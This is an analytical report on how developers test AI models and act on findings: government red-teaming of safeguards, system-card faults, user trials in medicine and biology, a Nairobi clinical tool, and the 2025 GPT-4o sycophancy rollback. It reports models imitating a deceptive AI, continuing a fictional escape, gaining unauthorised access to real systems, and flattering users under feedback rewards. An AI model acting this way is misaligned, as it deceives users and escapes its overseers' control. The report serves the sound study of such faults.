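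Another fault reported in the card was harder to remove. An early snapshot of the model sometimes behaved like the fictional deceptive AI in one of Anthropic's own studies, because its training data included about 150,000 published transcripts from that study. Anthropic added training examples that largely but not completely removed the behaviour. Because the model had been trained on the transcripts, the company could also no longer rely on evaluations based on that study.

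In fictional scenarios where a copy of the final model had left Anthropic's computers without permission, the model would also generally continue the escape. Ordinary training had done little to discourage this. Anthropic added a correction only very late, so the behaviour was still largely present at release, and the company relied on its security to make that tolerable. Early testing gives a developer time to act on such a fault, but early snapshots are often incoherent, and some of their faults disappear with further training anyway.

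### Government testers

By 2025 two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), were regularly testing models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI found two new security flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other sites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

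This is good evidence that outsiders can find what a developer misses. OpenAI had tested the product itself, and even CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. However, the fix came after release. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked, and then red-teamed the version people were already using. The repair was quick, presumably because part of the problem was ordinary software, which can be corrected without retraining a model.

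From May 2025, before either product was released, a UK AISI team attacked prototypes of the safeguards against biological misuse for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the team attacked them again, with meetings roughly every week until both products were out. The team filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the fault, OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected how it enforced its policies or trained its filters further.

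The process closely resembles the repeated trial and revision that instructional designers recommend. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a general way past them took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. However, OpenAI published no figures for the improvement, and the people who judged it had helped to produce it, which Scriven would have advised against. The testers also had inside information and accounts that OpenAI had agreed not to ban, so they found some weaknesses that few real attackers would have reached.

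Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, describes similar work on the filters that guard its Claude models. The two institutes tested several versions of the filters before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued testing afterwards. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found. For one weakness it redesigned the filtering system, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones. It was still working on another when it published this account. Anthropic does not say which weaknesses the institutes found before release, so it is unclear how many of the fixes were in place for the first users.

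The institutes have endorsed these accounts but added little to them. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote of "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' posts, as did Britain's AI Security Institute. Their endorsement is some evidence for the accounts, since either could have objected. The British institute also says its work is meant both to help governments understand the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems, so the same tests are both summative and formative in Scriven's terms.

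The table below lists the cases from 2023 to 2025 in which developers' records link a fault or group of faults to a change.

| Record | Who tested | Version tested | Kind of fault | What changed | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-4 | More than 50 outside experts | Early versions, then versions with some safeguards | Harmful advice and hateful content | Training to refuse, partly on the experts' prompts; more monitoring | Several rounds; hand-picked answers published |
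| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, and Apollo on one snapshot | Early snapshots | Obeying harmful system prompts | Return of the missing dataset; other changes to training | Yes, by Anthropic; no repeat of Apollo's tests |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Early snapshot | Imitating a deceptive AI from published research | New training examples | Yes; largely gone |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Versions up to the final model | Continuing a fictional escape | Late correction in training | Yes; still largely present |
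| OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Released product | Two security flaws | Repair within one business day | None reported |
| OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | UK AISI | Prototypes and later versions | Gaps in safeguards against biological misuse | Product settings, enforcement and filters | Yes, repeatedly |
| Anthropic on Claude's misuse filters | CAISI and UK AISI | Versions before and after release | Ways past the filters | Patches and a redesign | Access to later versions; no results published |

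### Known faults in 2026

The records from 2026 include much about faults that developers knew of but had not removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reported that the model was worse than Claude Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and about influence operations. In tests of coding and computer use without the finished product's extra safeguards, it also refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Anthropic gave its filters against help with cyberattacks a temporarily wider safety margin while it worked on reducing false alarms.

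Developers sometimes address a fault without changing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, describes faults that the company mostly handled by changing the system prompt in its own chat app, leaving the fix in training to later releases. Changing a prompt is quick, but it doesn't help businesses that use the model with their own instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that the company had retuned its safeguards to give fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. False alarms affect legitimate users, so Anthropic may have been learning from them, although its own tests could also have measured the problem.

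For GPT-6 Astra, also from September, OpenAI reported that internal and external testers had tried to get past the safeguards and that it had made repairs afterwards. It found the model significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. Shortly before the release, OpenAI had described further safeguards added since a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. As with GPT-4, a comparison with an older model is evidence of improvement, but it can't show which tester's findings were responsible. Google was more specific in its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, which described a training run that had accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning.

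Two faults that Anthropic had already described in system cards contributed to more serious incidents that summer. In July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after an error in an outside firm's test environment had connected them to the internet. UK AISI reported another incident in August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and the two faults, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

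Anthropic had found these faults and told the public about them before the incidents. It may have tried to train them out and failed. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the product on sale might have behaved better. Still, Anthropic announced a round of changes within about a month of its July report, and it seems to have acted more urgently after the incidents than after it first described the faults. OpenAI, whose models also went beyond the limits of a UK AISI test that summer, responded partly by proposing safer ways to run such tests.

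### Where ordinary users took part

Every case in the table began with specialists or the developer's own staff. Ordinary users appear elsewhere in the records, usually with less detail about what changed because of them. Before the wide release of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, OpenAI gave a varied group of early users access to it and included a section in the system card on what it learned from them.

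For GPT-4o, a later model that could also hold spoken conversations, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers. They started on early snapshots of the model, and OpenAI turned the risks they identified into repeatable measurements. In the last phase, according to OpenAI, 65 red-teamers tested final release candidates through the voice feature in the iPhone app. This was close to normal use, except that the testers were looking for problems.

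Anthropic reviewed pilot use of Claude Opus 4 inside and outside the company for signs of hidden goals, and found none. To test for sycophancy, it had an AI program play the users, including manic and delusional ones. This is a reasonable way to check many snapshots of the model without exposing a vulnerable person to a faulty one. But the test covers only what the model wrote, because a simulated user can't leave the conversation with a false belief and act on it.

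The early customers of Anthropic's newest models are closer to ordinary users. Anthropic let some customers run their own tests on Claude Fable 5 and printed their feedback on the launch page. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the launch page for a later upgrade in November, reports that testers found the new models communicated more clearly. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, treats the published feedback on 5.2 as testimonials and believes that AI wrote them. Customers may well have complained too, and Anthropic may have acted on their complaints, but no company would print them on a launch page.

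One trial of Mythos 5.2 came close to a tryout with a debriefing, although the participants were experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the account in the system card's chapter on biological risks. Skilled teams had 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific task with the model's help. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in that time without the model. They also reported significant practical problems, which Anthropic attributed more to the products and tools around the model than to the model itself. Anthropic found that the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

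A scientist using the model for legitimate research would want those faults fixed. But Anthropic ran the trial to decide whether the model had become dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards, and its poor judgement was reassuring for that purpose. Anthropic had similarly counted Claude Opus 5.5's failure to improve on several weaknesses as a reason to keep that model in the lower risk category. The results could still help improve the model, but fixing the same weaknesses might also make it more useful to someone designing a weapon.

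Developers have good reasons to keep ordinary people away from early snapshots. An early model may plan a terrorist attack when asked, and GPT-4, before it was trained to follow instructions, was so awkward to use that even experts struggled to test it for faults. Both reasons are weak for a version a few weeks from release.

### Complaints about red-teaming reports

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed red-teaming exercises in the AI industry and the research on them. It found that the exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what the testers examined, who they were and what resources they had. The exercises also differed in what happened afterwards, including whether anyone published the findings or acted on them. The researchers thought that red-teaming could be valuable inside a company, but that treating it as a remedy for every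 risk came close to "security theater".

Part of this criticism is out of date, because the 2025 accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic describe what the companies did about the institutes' findings. But the scope of outside testing still varies enormously. Apollo looked for deception in an early snapshot, while CAISI looked for ways to break into a finished product, so a buyer learns very little from knowing only that a model has been through outside testing. Some models also came out without a report. Fortune noted in May 2025 that Google and OpenAI had recently faced criticism for late or missing model cards, which are much the same as system cards.

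Mowshowitz's newer objection is that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over its higher threshold for biological risk, though he agrees that the model did not reach it. He also doubts that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His complaint is about a release decision, but it also applies to fixing faults. Unless a developer says beforehand what result would lead to a change, it is hard to show later that the test could have made any difference.

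Developers have acknowledged some limits of their testing and reporting. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI described its red-teaming as useful but not comprehensive, and said it was using the term loosely for several kinds of testing. It was looking for clearer terms to avoid giving false assurance. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI warned that later updates might make the released model's scores differ slightly from the published results. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report included an appendix on how early alignment evaluations had influenced training, which is the kind of information critics had found missing.

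Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes minor incidents, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic withheld some details and the names of the organisations involved, both to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and because the organisations had asked it to. Avoiding such exposure is a fair reason to withhold details while a flaw is still open, but a poor one once the flaw has been repaired, or for a fault like bad medical advice, where secrecy protects nobody.

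System cards sometimes need correcting. The day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that it had attributed to the new model but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. It listed the correction with a date, which is good practice, but people outside the company would be unable to detect most mistakes about which version did what.

Developers also choose which faults to report. They have a motive to leave out embarrassing ones they couldn't fix, though the cards for Claude Opus 4 and 5.5 show that they publish some. They may also leave out hundreds of small repairs that seemed too dull to mention. It is also uncertain how accurately they credit outsiders for fixes. A company might play down an outsider's contribution to protect its reputation, or exaggerate it to stay on good terms with a government. Even a company trying to be accurate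 could get it wrong, like the instructional designers who believed they had used more feedback than they had.

None of these cases includes a version of the model developed without the testing. OpenAI did not train a second GPT-4 without the experts' prompts, and Anthropic might have noticed the missing dataset later in some other way. Bordonaro's designers apparently improved their article without seeing any readers' answers, so a model's improvement may not be due to the testers.

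Developers could settle some of this with little effort. Before an outside group starts work, a company could deposit a dated list of the faults its staff already know about, then compare it with what the group finds. With Claude Opus 4, that would have shown what Apollo added. Measuring the effect on the finished product would take more work, because the company would have to make two revisions of the same version, one with the outsiders' findings and one without. The misuse filters would be a sensible place to start, since a company can revise them without retraining the whole model.

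## Controlled trials with ordinary users

Developers' records contain little evidence of what ordinary users would have found, because ordinary users did so little of the testing. Academic researchers have started to study this with randomised trials that compare people working with and without an AI model. One trial also included automatic tests of the same models, so its results help separate the problems that any test would find from those that appeared only when members of the public took part.

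### Ten scenarios, three models and a control group

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine that they were ill and decide what to do. Three doctors had written ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache during an evening at the cinema.

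The researchers recruited people through an online panel, balanced each group to resemble the UK population, and paid each person £2.25. Participants read up to two scenarios. For each one, they chose a healthcare service and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download, and a third used Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers.

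The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did about as well as the controls at choosing a course of action but significantly worse at naming conditions. The controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

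The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% may exaggerate the loss. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer because both groups were people scored by the same rule. The models also chose the wrong course of action more than four times in ten when they had all the facts, a fault that a developer can find without users.

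### Where the conversations broke down

Some of the information disappeared before the model gave its answer, and more disappeared afterwards.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss came mostly from what people typed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out something the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other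 causes.

The second loss occurred when many participants left out of their answers a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were right. Only slightly more of the conditions in participants' final lists were right (38.7%), so people apparently had little idea which suggestions to believe. One participant justified a choice by saying that the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

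The models made mistakes too. One recommended part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. In the most alarming case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, which told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the first user had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign, and the model may have been responding sensibly to that detail. It was still wrong to tell the other user to lie down, since a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be a sign of meningitis.

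The participants shouldn't be blamed for leaving things out, because patients don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients interact with AI at Mass General Brigham, suggested that the models are weak because they learn from textbooks and case reports and get far less practice at the free-form decisions that doctors learn to make through experience. A developer who saw these transcripts could try training the model to ask more questions before suggesting anything, or to say plainly which possibility is the most urgent.

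Asking participants what they thought of the models would probably not have revealed the problem. In a survey afterwards, GPT-4o users were significantly more likely than the controls to say they would recommend such models to friends and family for medical purposes, though they had done no better on one question and worse on the other.

On the four-part test for a useful tryout, the trial revealed a fault and gives good evidence that common automatic methods would have missed it. The researchers scored the models on 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions. Some models scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of the people using them got the scenario right. The trial did not include red-teamers, so it offers no direct comparison with experts. A doctor reading the transcripts would easily recognise the bad advice, but might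 not prompt it when testing the model, because a doctor would tend to mention that the headache was sudden.

### Simulated patients

Testing conversations would be much cheaper with a second AI model playing the user. Bean and colleagues also tried this, telling GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, giving it a scenario and having it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

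The simulated patients mostly didn't struggle with the same scenarios as real people. If they had, the simulation could still have been useful despite being too optimistic. When simulated patients did ten percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real participants did only about two or three points better at choosing the right action, and no better at naming conditions. The simulated patients also varied far less than real participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. A developer using them to decide which kinds of medical question needed work would often have picked the wrong ones. However, this was only one simulator with one set of instructions, and a better one might match real people more closely.

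*Lost in Simulation* (2026), which tested AI agents that carry out tasks for a user, also found differences between simulated and human users. Their conversations had similar numbers of turns and of words per turn, but the simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for humans, and said things like "please" or "sorry" in 39.2%, compared with 19.9%. Telling the simulator to be less polite narrowed some of the gaps between simulated and human results, so developers can correct some of these faults once they know about them.

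Researchers keep using simulated users because studies with real users are expensive. *Ask or Answer* (2026), which concerns how an AI should respond to people with false beliefs about health, cites both cost and difficulty. Human annotators checked the simulator by rating whether it kept to its assigned level of health knowledge and strength of belief. Those ratings measured consistency, and a simulator could play a stubborn patient consistently without behaving much like a real one.

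Finding out whether user trials change what gets fixed requires conversations with real people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) collected 909 of them, about maths problems and writing documents, to compare with simulated ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers another method of comparison and warns that a poor simulation can make a study's conclusions invalid. Developers could reuse such collections, but people may talk differently to a newer model, so somebody would have to keep collecting new conversations.

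### Do newer models have the same problem?

The participants in the medical trial used their models between August and October 2024. By the time the results came out, OpenAI could reply that it had phased out the version in the trial, and that its internal data showed many newer models were far less likely to make common mistakes about health (Crooks and Liars, 2026). The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* faulted the researchers for giving the models no system prompt, which can change how a model deals with users, and for not testing reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

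These are fair criticisms of the trial as a guide to current products, but OpenAI's reply doesn't quite address the main finding. The 2024 models could already identify most of the relevant conditions. The trouble was in exchanging information with people who did not know what to say, so a lower error rate would help only if it persisted when such people used the models.

Newer models may not have given better advice even on their own. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, put 45 short cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each. This test also had no human users. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models did not do better overall, although reasoning models were better at recognising when a patient could safely stay at home. A model could make fewer factual mistakes without getting better at judging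 urgency, so the result conflicts with OpenAI's account less than it seems to.

Repeating the human trial with current models is the obvious way to settle this. Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China has completed a similar trial, listed in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, in which people diagnosed common diseases with the help of either an AI model or an ordinary web search. Even a good result there would not show how these systems perform when real patients are deciding whether to get help, which Ranji regards as the decisive question in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. People paid £2.25 to read about an imaginary headache are less frightened than people who have one, and may be less careful.

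### A trial that measured a risk

A user trial can also measure whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on biology tasks that could have both legitimate and harmful uses. Half could use the internet but no AI models. The others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

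Only four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Nine successes are too few to estimate the effect precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to an increase of more than two and a half times. The other measures were more informative. People with AI models succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant, and they tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little, and a very large effect is unlikely.

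Models had beaten experts on written biology tests, but they helped novices much less than one might have expected from those tests alone. The medical trial found a similar gap, though here it was reassuring. A developer who relied on written tests would have overestimated both how much these models could help a sick person and how much they could help a novice do harm.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

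### Revising a clinical assistant in Nairobi

Nobody revised a model during either of these trials. A study of AI Consult comes closer to a full tryout, although its users were clinicians rather than the public. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built the tool and studied it with OpenAI. AI Consult sends a clinician's notes to GPT-4o during a patient's visit. The clinician then sees a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing.

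An earlier version had waited for the clinician to click a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct. Penda therefore made the new version run automatically and tested it with clinicians before and during the rollout, which led to many changes:

- Penda had considered checking the notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so the tool now checks each part of the notes as the clinician finishes it.
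- Acknowledging one red alert could set off another check on unfinished notes, and so another alert. Engineers removed that trigger.
- The first design showed nothing when there was no problem, so clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was on its way. Penda added the green tick.
- Red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, and the tool asked for diagnostic tests that Penda's clinics didn't have. Penda rewrote the instructions to the model.
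- Staff who watched clinicians at work in every clinic discovered that the tool had become slow, because so many people were using it at once. Engineers got the average response below three seconds.

Penda changed the product around the model but not the model itself. Several of these faults could not be seen in the model's answers. An expert could have approved every piece of advice without realising that it arrived too late to use. Some of the faults could have been found without the trial. Pre-deployment testing had missed the slowness, but engineers could have found it by simulating hundreds of simultaneous requests, and a Penda doctor reading the output could have pointed out that the clinics lacked certain tests. The missing green tick is the best example of a fault that could only be found with users, because somebody had to see clinicians waiting for nothing.

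It is harder to say whether the changes improved care. Penda randomly assigned about half its clinicians to get the tool, and independent doctors rated a sample of visits without knowing who had used it. The table shows how many fewer errors clinicians with the tool made than those without it, in the first month, while Penda was still revising the tool, and in the next seven weeks. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

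| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Three of the four figures improved, but by a rough calculation from the published intervals, only the improvement in history-taking is larger than chance would easily explain, and only barely. The bigger difficulty is that, at the same time, Penda was trying to get clinicians to stop ignoring good advice. From March it coached them, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions, and told each clinician how he or she compared with others. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from between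 35% and 40% to 20%. Korom and colleagues credit both the revisions and the coaching, and the study's design cannot separate their effects. Penda could have separated them by giving some clinicians the old version and others the new one, with the same coaching for everyone. It also had no version that its engineers had improved without clinicians' feedback, the comparison that cast doubt on the value of tryouts in Bordonaro's results.

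In a second randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether the revised tool improved patients' health. They followed more than 9,000 patients from April to July 2025 and gave clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool. Doctors gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had AI Consult. But treatment failed for 2.2% of those clinicians' patients, compared with 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the tool but was not statistically significant. The revised tool apparently improved what clinicians wrote down, but any benefit to patients over the next two weeks was too small for the trial to detect.

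### Should user trials be routine?

Bean and colleagues recommend testing with human users before anyone deploys a model in healthcare. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, make a broader case, drawing on how other industries test medicines, cars and aircraft. They cite a review that found that fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 took account of how people interact with it. They accept testing the model alone for some questions, such as whether a statement is true, but finding out whether people will believe a false statement requires people. They also want developers to use the results of realistic tests to improve cheaper ones. For example, if programmers keep misusing code that works, developers can add an automatic test of whether code is easy to read.

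Government programmes might do some of this work. Weidinger and colleagues mention an early publicly funded effort, a pilot of NIST's ARIA programme, whose plan includes a field-testing level.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, would change what evaluators measure. They reviewed 28 cases from fields such as education, healthcare and software in which good test scores did not lead to useful results. A collection of failures can't show how common failure is, but it does illustrate the problem. Their proposal is to measure a system's utility as the change in what a person can do:

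U = C_after − C_before

C stands for a set of measures of a person's ability to reach a goal, such as the quality of their decisions or how much they remember later. C_before can be the person's ability before using the system, or what they could do without help at the same point in time. The second is often the better choice because people also improve with practice, but it usually requires a control group, since evaluators cannot observe the same person with and without help at once. Evaluators could also use the formula to detect a harm that short trials miss, where someone does better with the system but worse once it is taken away. To make all this affordable, Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using simulated users for part of the work, though the medical trial gives some reason to distrust such simulations.

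The most common objection to human trials is their cost, which depends heavily on what a trial is meant to detect. The medical trial paid its 1,298 participants about £2,900 in total, not counting the time of the doctors and researchers. Weidinger and colleagues report that running one large collection of automatic tests on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone. The biology trial took up to 24,000 hours of participants' time and recorded only nine successes. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. A company can therefore easily pay for a trial that shows people leave out their symptoms, but probably not for one that shows, before release, whether its model slightly changes how many people die.

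Delay is less of an obstacle than the publication dates suggest. The medical trial collected its data in under eight weeks, but the article didn't appear until nearly 16 months later. A company testing its own model wouldn't have to wait for a journal, although eight weeks is still a long time when competitors release models every few months. It could also start with a much smaller trial. The researchers ran three small pilots and rewrote the experiment's instructions as a result.

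The strongest objection, at least to trials by outsiders, is that the results go out of date, since outsiders usually get a model only after its release. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their findings apply only to one version of one model at one time. A reassuring result about a risk is especially likely to go out of date because the next model may be more capable, so nobody should treat the biology trial as evidence about the models of late 2026. A developer can avoid much of this problem by testing a version that is nearly ready for release. It could repeat the medical trial on each new model for a few thousand pounds in payments to participants, but it would have to write new scenarios, since the original ten are now public and may be in the training data.

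## What ratings, usage logs and interviews tell developers

Once a product is on sale, its developer has millions of users, who leave ratings and records of everything they typed. The developer could still interview a sample of them, so the question is whether the ratings and records make interviews unnecessary.

It helps to distinguish four kinds of evidence that developers get from users. Users choose between two answers or two versions. They rate an answer, usually with a thumb up or down. Their activity is logged, which shows, for example, whether they came back the next day. In interviews, they say what they were trying to do and what they thought of the result. In April 2025 OpenAI had favourable choices, ratings and usage figures for a new version of GPT-4o, but withdrew it within days because it was too flattering.

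### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the episode to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and gave far more detail about the testing. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added recollections from The New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

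Engineers had made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and offered these to a small share of users in an A/B test. A version that staff called HH won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

OpenAI also has expert staff chat with each new model before release, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the new version felt slightly off, but accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a diagnosis, which is worse than ignoring the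 vague unease described in its own account.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Some OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, but their work was not yet part of the release process. So the people deciding had good scores and satisfied users as evidence for releasing the update, and only a feeling as evidence against it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

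Willison (2025), a software developer who comments on AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argued that the release was premature under OpenAI's own safety commitments. Both criticisms seem fair, but a general rule is harder to set because OpenAI has not said how often its testers dislike an update that turns out to be fine.

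The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The public hated a version that trial users had liked, but the two groups may not have been very different. An A/B test adds up all users' reactions, so a version can win even if a sizeable minority can't stand it. People who complained in public also said what was wrong, which users can't do by clicking thumbs up or down or by coming back. Flattery may also be easier to notice in a screenshot of a stranger's conversation than in a response to one's own idea.

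Restoring the previous version, from late March, did not completely remove the fault, because that version was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted this at the time. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### How a thumbs-up can weaken a restraint

OpenAI's training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

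A simplified version with two signals shows how that can happen. The total reward for an answer is

R = w_p r_p + w_u r_u

where r_p is the score from the primary signal, r_u is the score from users' feedback, and the two weights, w_p and w_u, add up to 1. Suppose that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the feedback signal scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. Flattery then earns the larger reward as soon as w_u exceeds 0.4. Nobody has to change the primary signal. It simply counts for less.

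These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own, but they also illustrate another part of its explanation, that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. In the example, one feedback signal with a weight of 0.25 does no harm, but adding a second with the same leaning and weight makes the flattering answer win. A developer who tested the two additions separately would have found nothing wrong.

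OpenAI had trained the model partly to please users. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it also checked whether users were pleased, using measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so developers could still use those ratings to decide which conversations to read. A thumbs-up is much less informative, because users may give one to a flattering answer as well as a correct one.

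### What OpenAI promised and what followed

The two accounts list many promised improvements, some easy to trace in later records and others almost impossible to check from outside.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Tests of GPT-5 on prepared conversations and in early A/B tests |
| Steer models away from sycophancy | A changed system prompt for GPT-4o; a sycophancy score in GPT-5's training |
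| Look for problems beyond sycophancy | New tests, including one for emotional reliance, by October 2025 |
| Let users choose a personality | Several on offer by autumn 2025 |
| More user testing before release, sometimes in an opt-in "alpha" phase | No alpha phase in the GPT-5 card's section on sycophancy |
| Let concerns about behaviour block a launch | Hard to check, since a blocked launch may never become public |
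| Give long-term satisfaction more weight | Hard to check without knowing the weights |

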